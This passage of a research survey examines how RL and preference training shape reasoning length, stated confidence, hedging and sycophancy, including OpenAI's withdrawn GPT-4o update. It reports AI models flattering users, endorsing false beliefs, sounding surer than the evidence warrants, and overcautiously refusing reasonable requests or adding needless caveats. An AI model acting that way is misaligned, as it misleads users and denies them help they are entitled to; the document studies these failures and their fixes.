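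In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with several length penalties at different strengths. One of these, the adaptive length penalty, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts an amount proportional to the response's length. It subtracts more per token on easy problems, which the model usually solves. Varying the strength produced models that differed in average response length but otherwise had the same training setup.

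Accuracy often rose with length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base with this penalty got 24.7% of its attempts right, using about 6,600 tokens each. Without a penalty, the model used more than 12,000 tokens and got 19.5% right. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did best at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks, and its accuracy also peaked on the programming benchmarks.

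Nohara and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Very long responses might have run out of space before reaching an answer, but doubling the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens left the pattern in place. Models with short responses might have learned less because they processed fewer tokens in training, but they still did worse when every model had the same computing time.

To see why very short and very long reasoning both do badly, the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and measured how often the most common answer was correct and what share of the answers differed from it. Models with very short reasoning often gave no consistent answer, and their most common answer was wrong more often. With longer reasoning, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but past a certain length, more of the individual answers differed from it.

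Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how these effects can produce a peak. For simplicity, an attempt counts as correct only if it matches the most common answer and that answer is correct.

| Reasoning | Problems where the most common answer is correct | Attempts that match it | Attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Medium | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Long | 65% | 55% | 36% |

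The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. Here the medium version is best for asking a question once, and the long one for asking it many times and taking the most common answer.

The peak doesn't appear in every result. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, the two Qwen models' accuracy kept rising up to the longest responses tested, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the best length for these problems may be longer than any they tested. Qwen3-1.7B without a penalty also matched or slightly beat its best penalized version.

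Li and colleagues found a similar peak when they varied α in GR³, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| α | AIME 2024: tokens | Accuracy | MATH-500: tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6,316 | 34.9% | 848 | 83.0% |
| 0.50 | 7,923 | 40.5% | 1,705 | 87.1% |
| 0.33 | 8,381 | 45.2% | 2,214 | 89.3% |
| 0.20 | 10,174 | 45.1% | 2,838 | 88.9% |
| 0.10 | 10,759 | 43.2% | 3,419 | 88.2% |
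| No penalty | 13,054 | 39.6% | 7,138 | 85.6% |

The best version used about 8,400 tokens on the harder AIME problems and 2,200 on MATH-500, so a single fixed length would suit at most one of the two. On a third benchmark, AMC 2023, accuracy stayed between 81% and 83% at every setting except the strongest penalty, which lowered it to 75%.

A penalty that adapts to each problem can still make responses too short. One method from Arora and Zanette (2025) measures how many standard deviations a correct response's length is from the average for that problem. On an easy problem, responses may differ by only a few tokens, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. On a hard problem, where lengths vary by thousands of tokens, the same few tokens add almost no penalty. In Li and colleagues' test, a model trained this way still used 10,412 tokens per AIME problem,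 but its accuracy on the easier MATH-500 was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for plain GRPO. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, it wrote one line of reasoning and got the answer wrong.

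## Does training make models too sure or too hedged?

Preference training tends to make models sound surer, because raters and reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Training to correct this can then make a model too hesitant. The right level of confidence depends on the evidence, so the same model can be too sure on hard questions and too hesitant on easy ones.

### Wording, internal confidence and accuracy

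How assertive an answer sounds, how confident the model is internally and how often it is right are three different things. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia 20 times, and it answers "Canberra" 14 times and "Sydney" six times. Measured by how often its answers agree, its internal confidence in Canberra is 70%. If every answer begins "The capital is", the wording is equally assertive for both cities. Accuracy is the share of right answers over many questions.

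Researchers measure how confident wording sounds by counting phrases or by asking people. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched answers for 76 phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain", and 105 that weaken it, such as "I'm not sure". Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, had people rate the assertiveness of 800 texts and trained models to predict the ratings.

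Researchers can measure a model's internal confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to its words, checking how often its repeated answers agree, or asking it for a number. The number is part of the response, so training can change it without changing the other two measures.

Two statistics compare confidence with accuracy. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Errors in different groups can't cancel, but ECE doesn't show whether the model was too sure or too hesitant.

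A model can report accurate confidence levels and still mislead people with its wording. DeVilling's essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, but always writes "The answer is X". Its confidence levels are perfectly calibrated, yet anyone who trusts the sentences will be wrong 15 times.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind. GPT-4 judged whether political claims were true, explained each verdict and gave a certainty score, which the researchers adjusted to fit GPT-4's accuracy. They then asked 467 people how assertive the explanations sounded. For explanations in their original wording, the correlation between certainty and perceived assertiveness was only 0.19. Because the certainty score started as a number GPT-4 stated, this result compares two things the model wrote and doesn't directly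 measure its internal confidence.

### Why raters and reward models favour confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after preference training. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The original models used a wide range of scores, while the versions trained with either DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) gave mostly high scores.

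To find out why, Leng and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses already labeled as better and worse. They made two copies of each response and added a line stating high confidence (7 to 10) to one and low confidence (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even for the worse response in a pair. When the better response stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence, the reward models scored the worse response above the better one much more often than without the added lines.

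Human raters have a similar bias. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid the instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the responses. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive responses. They also reported more errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers checked carefully and found fewer.

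Assertiveness correlated with rated quality (0.68), but that may be because better answers sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model.

Zhou and colleagues found that raters in preference datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty. They also showed that readers treat a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. In a trivia game, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after a plain opening such as "The answer is", about as often as after an emphatic one. After a hedge, they relied on it only about 10% of the time.

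Newer reward models still penalize hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five reward models they tested tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, whereas OpenAI's ranking of outcomes puts the hedged wrong answer higher. When the hedge was added to the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

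The reward seems to be highest for plain statements, rather than for emphatic or hedged ones. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of research on how models express uncertainty, describes reward models that scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a similar pattern in language models that act as judges. Most were biased against both emphatic and hedged phrases, but more strongly against hedged ones. A plain statement is the right choice only when the evidence is strong, so a reward that is always highest for plain statements would encourage them for guesses too.

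The effect of RLHF also depends on how researchers measure confidence. According to the same survey, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF worsened the calibration of the probabilities models assign to words but improved the calibration of the confidence they state as a number.

### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues developed two fixes. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before reinforcement learning begins:

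1. Take existing preference pairs in which one response is clearly better.
2. Make a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of both responses.
3. Fine-tune the reward model to score high confidence above low for the better response, and low above high for the worse one.
4. Use the new reward model in ordinary PPO training.

The loss in the third step applies the Bradley-Terry formula twice:

−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high)).

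The second fix, PPO-C, keeps the reward model and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement from a response, scores the rest as q, and compares q with a running average q̄ of recent scores. If the response stated a confidence of s, on a scale from 0 to 1, its final reward is

q + 2(q − q̄)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 2. A response that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 if it states 90% confidence and 2.2 if it states 10%. A response that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%.

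PPO-C rewards higher confidence for some responses and lower confidence for others, but never rewards a middle value most. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best value is 100% for any response likely to score above average and 0% for any other. A model that is 70% sure therefore earns no extra reward for stating 70%. Scoring rules, covered in a later section, can provide that reward. Like the other fix, PPO-C also relies on judgments of quality rather than a check of whether the answer is right.

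The table shows ECE, in percentage points, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Everyday knowledge | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
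| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Both fixes reduced the error on every test, with little change in accuracy compared with ordinary PPO. But ordinary PPO also reduced the error on four of the six tests, which seems to contradict the claim that RLHF makes models overconfident.

Higher accuracy explains most of the fall in expected calibration error (ECE) on four of the six tests. On everyday knowledge, ordinary PPO raised accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4%, and ECE fell from 20.8% to 17.3%. If the model was too sure at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which rose from 92.6% to 93.7%. This sum rose on all six tests, so the model apparently became slightly surer, but on four of them its accuracy rose by more. PPO changed Mistral-7B's accuracy less and raised its ECE on five of the six tests.

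The fixes did little to help the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over the six tests, Llama's AUC was 0.55 before RLHF, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C. The lower ECE therefore came mostly from stating less confidence overall.

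CDPO, a version for DPO, did better on this measure, raising Mistral's average AUC from 0.55 to 0.61. It also cut ECE on everyday knowledge from 17.7 to 5.1 points, but raised it from 8.5 to 9.7 on the science questions, where the model was right 89% of the time. By the same calculation, CDPO lowered stated confidence by 11 to 20 points on the other five tests, so the model had probably become too hesitant on the science questions, which were the easiest.

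Fein and colleagues show more directly that a correction can be too strong. They added a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label to answers, and removed the components of the reward model's activations associated with each label. The table gives the correlation between the label the reward model scored highest and whether it identified the right answer.

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
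|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

The best strength differs between models. Full strength doubles the correlation for the first model but cuts it by more than half for the other two, probably because the activations that carry a bias towards high confidence also carry information about whether the answer is right.

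### Why the average can look right

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Its stated confidence drops on the hard questions, but less than its accuracy does.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −15 | +15 | 0 |
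| The same gap if confidence falls by 15 points everywhere | −30 | 0 | −15 |

Average confidence equals accuracy, so overconfidence is zero, even though confidence is 15 points too low on every easy question and 15 points too high on every hard one. ECE is 15 points because it doesn't let the two gaps cancel. A general penalty on confidence could fix the hard questions, but it would double the error on the easy ones to 30 points and raise the average squared error from 225 to 450. The model needs to be more confident on easy questions and less confident on hard ones, and a reward that pushes confidence the same way on every question can't do both.

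Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 released models were overconfident on average, with 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across all tests. But most of the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

These tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one that varies only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability. For the one-year range, models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%.

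OpenAI's o3 had an average stated confidence of 54.1%, against a true probability of 54.2%, but its overconfidence rose with difficulty. The fitted slope of 0.189 implies that it would be about 11 points more overconfident on a question where the best possible guess succeeds 20% of the time than on one where it succeeds 80% of the time. The average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

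People show the same pattern, which Michael and colleagues attribute to noise. If confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy as questions get harder. This could happen without preference training, and comparing released models can't show how much training adds.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading detail in each problem. The models rated the hardest problems as hard, but on the rest, their ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded. The misleading detail hurt performance most on problems they rated as easy.

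### Do uncertainty words track confidence?

If a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but does so consistently, readers could still learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured the share that didn't contradict the sentence. They took the average share across all sentences with a given phrase as the internal confidence that goes with that phrase.

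Within one dataset, the averages predicted a model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 8 to 16 percentage points. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. Readers who learned what a hedge meant in trivia answers could therefore be misled by the same hedge in another subject.

Confidence also varied little between phrases, with a standard deviation within each dataset of only 8% to 29% of the average. Of the 13 models, 11 ranked phrases in much the same order across datasets, with a correlation of at least 0.68. But the ranking counted "no hedge" as a phrase, and leaving it out lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these two models, whether an answer contains a hedge is a better guide to confidence than which hedge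 it contains. Agreement between samples also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### Too many hedges and refusals

An overcautious model can add needless hedges or decline to answer questions it would have got right. To detect the second problem, a developer has to find out what the model would have said. Suppose it would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. Honesty training then raises the number it declines from five to 35. With invented figures, and with a right answer worth 2 and no answer worth 0, the results might be:

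| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 69 | 55 |
| Wrong answers | 26 | 10 |
| Declined | 5 | 35 |
| Accuracy when it answers | 73% | 85% |
| Total value if a wrong answer is worth −4 | 34 | 70 |
| Total value if a wrong answer is worth −1 | 112 | 100 |

Accuracy on the questions a model answers improves in both cases, but if mistakes do little harm, the training is an overcorrection. Safety training needs a similar check. Tests with only dangerous requests count every refusal as a success, so developers also need to include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

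When Hosking and colleagues told models to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, refusals of reasonable requests rose from 3.5% to 24%. Training a model to sound less sure might have the same side effect, though this result came from an instruction in the prompt. Ordinary preference comparisons would tend to discourage refusals, because a refusal lowered crowdworkers' ratings more than any other kind of error, including factual mistakes.

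An answer can also avoid commitment without hedging, by making only vague claims. Counting phrases such as "I'm not sure" would miss this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models disagreed with people in more than half of the comparisons designed to test vagueness.

In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic often add a caveat or a small disagreement when a plain "yes" or "no" would be correct. Horn suggests that the habit may come from efforts to avoid sycophancy, or from training that rewarded nuance. This is one user's observation, not a measurement, though OpenAI had itself reduced caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, which the next section discusses. Researchers could test the observation by counting caveats in replies to claims that are entirely correct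 and to claims that need qualification. If the two rates are about the same, readers can't use the presence of a caveat to judge whether a claim needs one.

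## Does agreeableness run away, and do the corrections overshoot?

Preference training can make a model agree with users more and more, and attempts to fix this can make it change its answers too rarely. Users are sometimes right, so the model should drop its answer when someone points out a real error, but it should usually keep its answer when someone only expresses doubt.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that we should judge a model's change of answer by the evidence it had at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. A model can follow good evidence to a wrong answer or guess the right one by luck.

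Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model is 90% sure of A. A user then says the answer is B. If this user is right 60% of the time on such questions, the odds of B rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which makes B 14% likely. If the user is right 95% of the time, the factor is 19 and B becomes 68% likely. The model should therefore keep A in the first case and switch to B in the second.

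We can treat agreeableness as the weight c that a model gives to the user's claim by raising the factor to the power c. The correct weight is 1.

| Weight on the claim | Belief in B if the user is right 60% of the time | Belief in B if the user is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 33% |
| 1 | 14% | 68% |
| 6 | 56% | over 99% |

The model is sycophantic at a weight of 6, where it gives in to someone who is right only slightly more than half the time, and stubborn at 0.5, where it rejects a correction from someone who is nearly always right.

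### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. They study the ideal policy, which is proportional to the reference model times e^(r/β). In this report's formulas β is the KL coefficient, whereas their paper uses β for its inverse.

Let g be any property of a response, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. Optimization changes the average of g by

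E_π[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, e^(r/β)) / Z, where Z = E_ref[e^(r/β)].

The covariance, taken over the reference model's responses, is positive if responses with more of the property tend to have higher values of e^(r/β). Since Z is always positive, training increases the property exactly when this covariance is positive.

For agreement, g is 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(r/β) among agreeing and correcting responses. The change in the agreement rate is then

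p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing response has a reward one point higher than every correcting response. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^(1/β):

| β | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conclude from the factor p(1 − p) that there is almost nothing to amplify if the reference model assigns high probability to its own answer whatever the user believes. This protection depends on β. In the example, a starting rate of 1% rises only to 2.7% at β = 1, but to more than 99% at β = 0.1.

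When optimization is weak, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change is approximately Cov_ref(g, r)/β. For agreement, this equals p(1 − p)/β times the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. For length with a linear reward r = wt, it equals s²w/β, the same shift in mean length as in the earlier section on overshoot.

Strong optimization can lower the agreement rate even when weaker optimization raises it, because e^(r/β) gives more of the weight to the highest rewards as β shrinks. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of correcting responses score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing responses then average 1 and correcting responses average 0.3. If the reference model agrees half the time, the rate rises to 55% at β = 2 but falls to 15% at β = 0.5, where the few corrections that score 3 get most of the weight.

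Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect but uses a response's rank instead of its exponentiated reward. If U is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than a given one, the mean of g changes by N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1)). If 20% of responses agree and the rest are corrections that all score lower, the selected response agrees unless all N samples are corrections. The rate of agreement is then 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16.

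### Where the reward gap comes from

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia trace the gap to the raters using pairs of one agreeing response and one correcting response. They average, over all such pairs, the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response. This average equals the mean reward gap if the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model is flexible and has unlimited data, because each pair's log-odds are then the difference between the two responses' scores.

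Raters can choose agreement more often than not and still produce a reward that favours correction on average. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it endorses something dangerous. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, because the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

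If the preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry, the raters' bias must outweigh the reward model's errors to guarantee that agreement gets a higher reward. Suppose the model's predicted probabilities for these pairs are off by an average of ε, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The reward gap is then at least the raters' average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). If the average error is two percentage points and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the subtracted term is 0.22. It would then be enough for raters to prefer the agreeing response about 56% of the time in every pair.

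Raters may prefer agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias toward agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture this but don't test it. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT collect ratings from the same users who wrote the prompts.

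### Testing for a reward gap

The researchers took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user to see how common reward gaps are. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as a tentative "Yes" to whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to correct it. They scored all 128 with three public reward models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher for the "are you sure" challenges. The correcting responses therefore scored higher on most prompts, but optimizing for these rewards could still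 increase sycophancy on about a third.

The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to a separate model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained version of this model was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF.

The experiment supports the link between reward and behaviour but doesn't test the link between raters and reward, because the researchers didn't measure the bias of the people whose comparisons trained the reward models. The instructions for the agreeing responses also ruled out acknowledging that the user might be wrong, so those responses may have sounded more confident, which reward models tend to favour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia acknowledge this problem. Some prompts had no false belief to correct, such as one that asked for the model's favourite colour and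 suggested blue.

### A penalty that stops the increase

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents training from raising the agreement rate is

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀)).

In the example with a constant one-point gap, λ is 1 at every β, and agreement stays at 20%. In the example with a few excellent corrections, λ is 0.40 at β = 2 and zero at β = 0.5, where training already makes the model less sycophantic.

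They prove that the penalized policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. The penalty changes how often the model agrees, but not which agreeing responses or which corrections it favours, so training can still improve the clarity or tone of both. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not generalize, so they also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising.

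This method keeps training from amplifying agreeableness, but it doesn't correct the level already in the reference model. If the reference model endorses 20% of unsupported false beliefs, the penalized policy still endorses 20%, although the right rate is close to zero.

The penalty also requires developers to detect agreement and know which beliefs are false. Suppose they instead penalize agreement on every prompt. If the reference model accepts correct claims 80% of the time and the reward has the same one-point gap, ordinary training at β = 1 would raise acceptance to 92%, but a penalty of 1 would keep it at 80%.

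Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia didn't test their penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of runaway agreeableness is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

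OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

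OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model gave responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The covariance result shows how a modest change in weights could have such a large effect. Suppose correction scores 1 point higher than agreement on the primary signal, but 1.5 points lower on user ratings. If user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, correction scores 0.25 points higher overall. If they make up 50%, agreement scores 0.25 points higher. For a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time, with β = 0.1, training lowers that rate to 2% in the first case and raises it to 75% in the second. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

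OpenAI's checks before release gave mostly favourable results:

- Automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Hands-on testing by experts didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off.
- No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.

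OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and so shared any bias in the new training signal.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

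This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company hasn't published versions of the model trained with and without the new signal, so we can't tell how much of the change came from user ratings.

### Too cold, too warm, too cautious

Users had the opposite complaint about the next model, GPT-5, which they said felt too cold. It replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on August 7, 2025, according to 9to5Mac. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI responded by having the model use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

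The later changes in the table come from OpenAI's release notes and its announcements of new models.

| Date | Model | Change that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer by default and more conversational |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational and better at adapting its tone |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
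| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer refusals, caveats and moralizing openings |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers about what it could say next |
| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More concise, with fewer emojis but the same warmth |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in conversation, with fewer overlong answers |

An example in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) shows what "warmer" meant. A user who had spilled coffee before a meeting asked whether everyone thought they were an idiot. Both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Thinking reassured the user. GPT-5 also suggested a stain remover and a spare top, while GPT-5.1 added that such moments make people more likable and called the user's reaction "resilience".

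By March 2026, OpenAI was responding to complaints about both warmth and caution. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it concedes that GPT-5.2 Instant could be preachy and could sound "cringe". When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 began by telling them they were "not broken". GPT-5.3 dropped that line but still told the user that dating there is harder for "high-quality people". An update can therefore remove an annoying phrase and leave much of the flattery in place.

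OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes making responses shorter and less cluttered while keeping the model's warmth. In August 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026, reports that OpenAI is putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when there is good reason to.

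This history fits the overshoot and overcorrection in the earlier round-by-round model, but it doesn't establish the cause. Warmth, caution and agreement are different traits. A model can greet a user kindly and still correct a mistake, and GPT-5.2's unnecessary refusals were a problem of caution. The changes also didn't all come from preference training. OpenAI's notes describe the January 2026 change as a system prompt update.

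Complaints from different users can also look like swings in the model. With hundreds of millions of users, any default will be too warm for some and too cold for others, and those who dislike the latest version have the most reason to complain. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* notes that users have formed attachments to ChatGPT's personality and "openly rebelled" when it changed. OpenAI responded to these differences by offering a choice of tones, such as "Friendly", "Candid" and "Efficient".

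OpenAI's announcements contain only selected examples. Better evidence would come from giving every model version the same prompts and measuring warmth, caveats and agreement separately.

### Stubbornness, the opposite failure

A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on a test where the user is always wrong. To detect stubbornness, researchers also have to give the model good reasons to change its answer.

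In their October 2026 study, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that supported a different answer from the model's own. They attributed the claim either to the user or to a source they described as reliable, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The model's original answer was correct on half the questions, and the suggested answer was correct on the other half. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggested answer.

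| Model | Suggested by the user | Suggested by a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 seems much better than Sonnet 5 at handling suggestions from users, but it also kept its own answer in nearly three-quarters of the cases where a reliable source disagreed. Sonnet 5 gave in to users far too easily, though it responded more to a reliable source than to a user.

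How often a model should change its answer depends on how sure it was to begin with. A model that is 99% sure of its answer should keep it even when a source that is right 95% of the time disagrees. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad point out that differences in initial confidence could explain why some models resist every kind of claim, so comparing Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 doesn't show that reducing sycophancy causes stubbornness.

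They have better evidence from changing one model at a time. They added system prompts that discouraged deference to the user and didn't mention other sources. They also steered the internal activations of open models. These changes made models less likely to adopt the user's suggestions, but also less likely to adopt those of reliable sources. The two drops correlated at 0.87 for the four commercial models they tested and 0.90 for two open ones.

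Editing the models' weights had a similar side effect. The researchers identified a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and performance on standard benchmarks stayed largely intact, but the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. At least some of the weights that support deference to users therefore also help the models accept valid corrections.

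Another experiment tested whether models agree in order to please the user. The researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, so sycophancy on factual questions may come largely from giving unsupported claims too much weight. The experiment didn't cover praise or emotional validation, which were prominent in the GPT-4o episode, and the study as a whole doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

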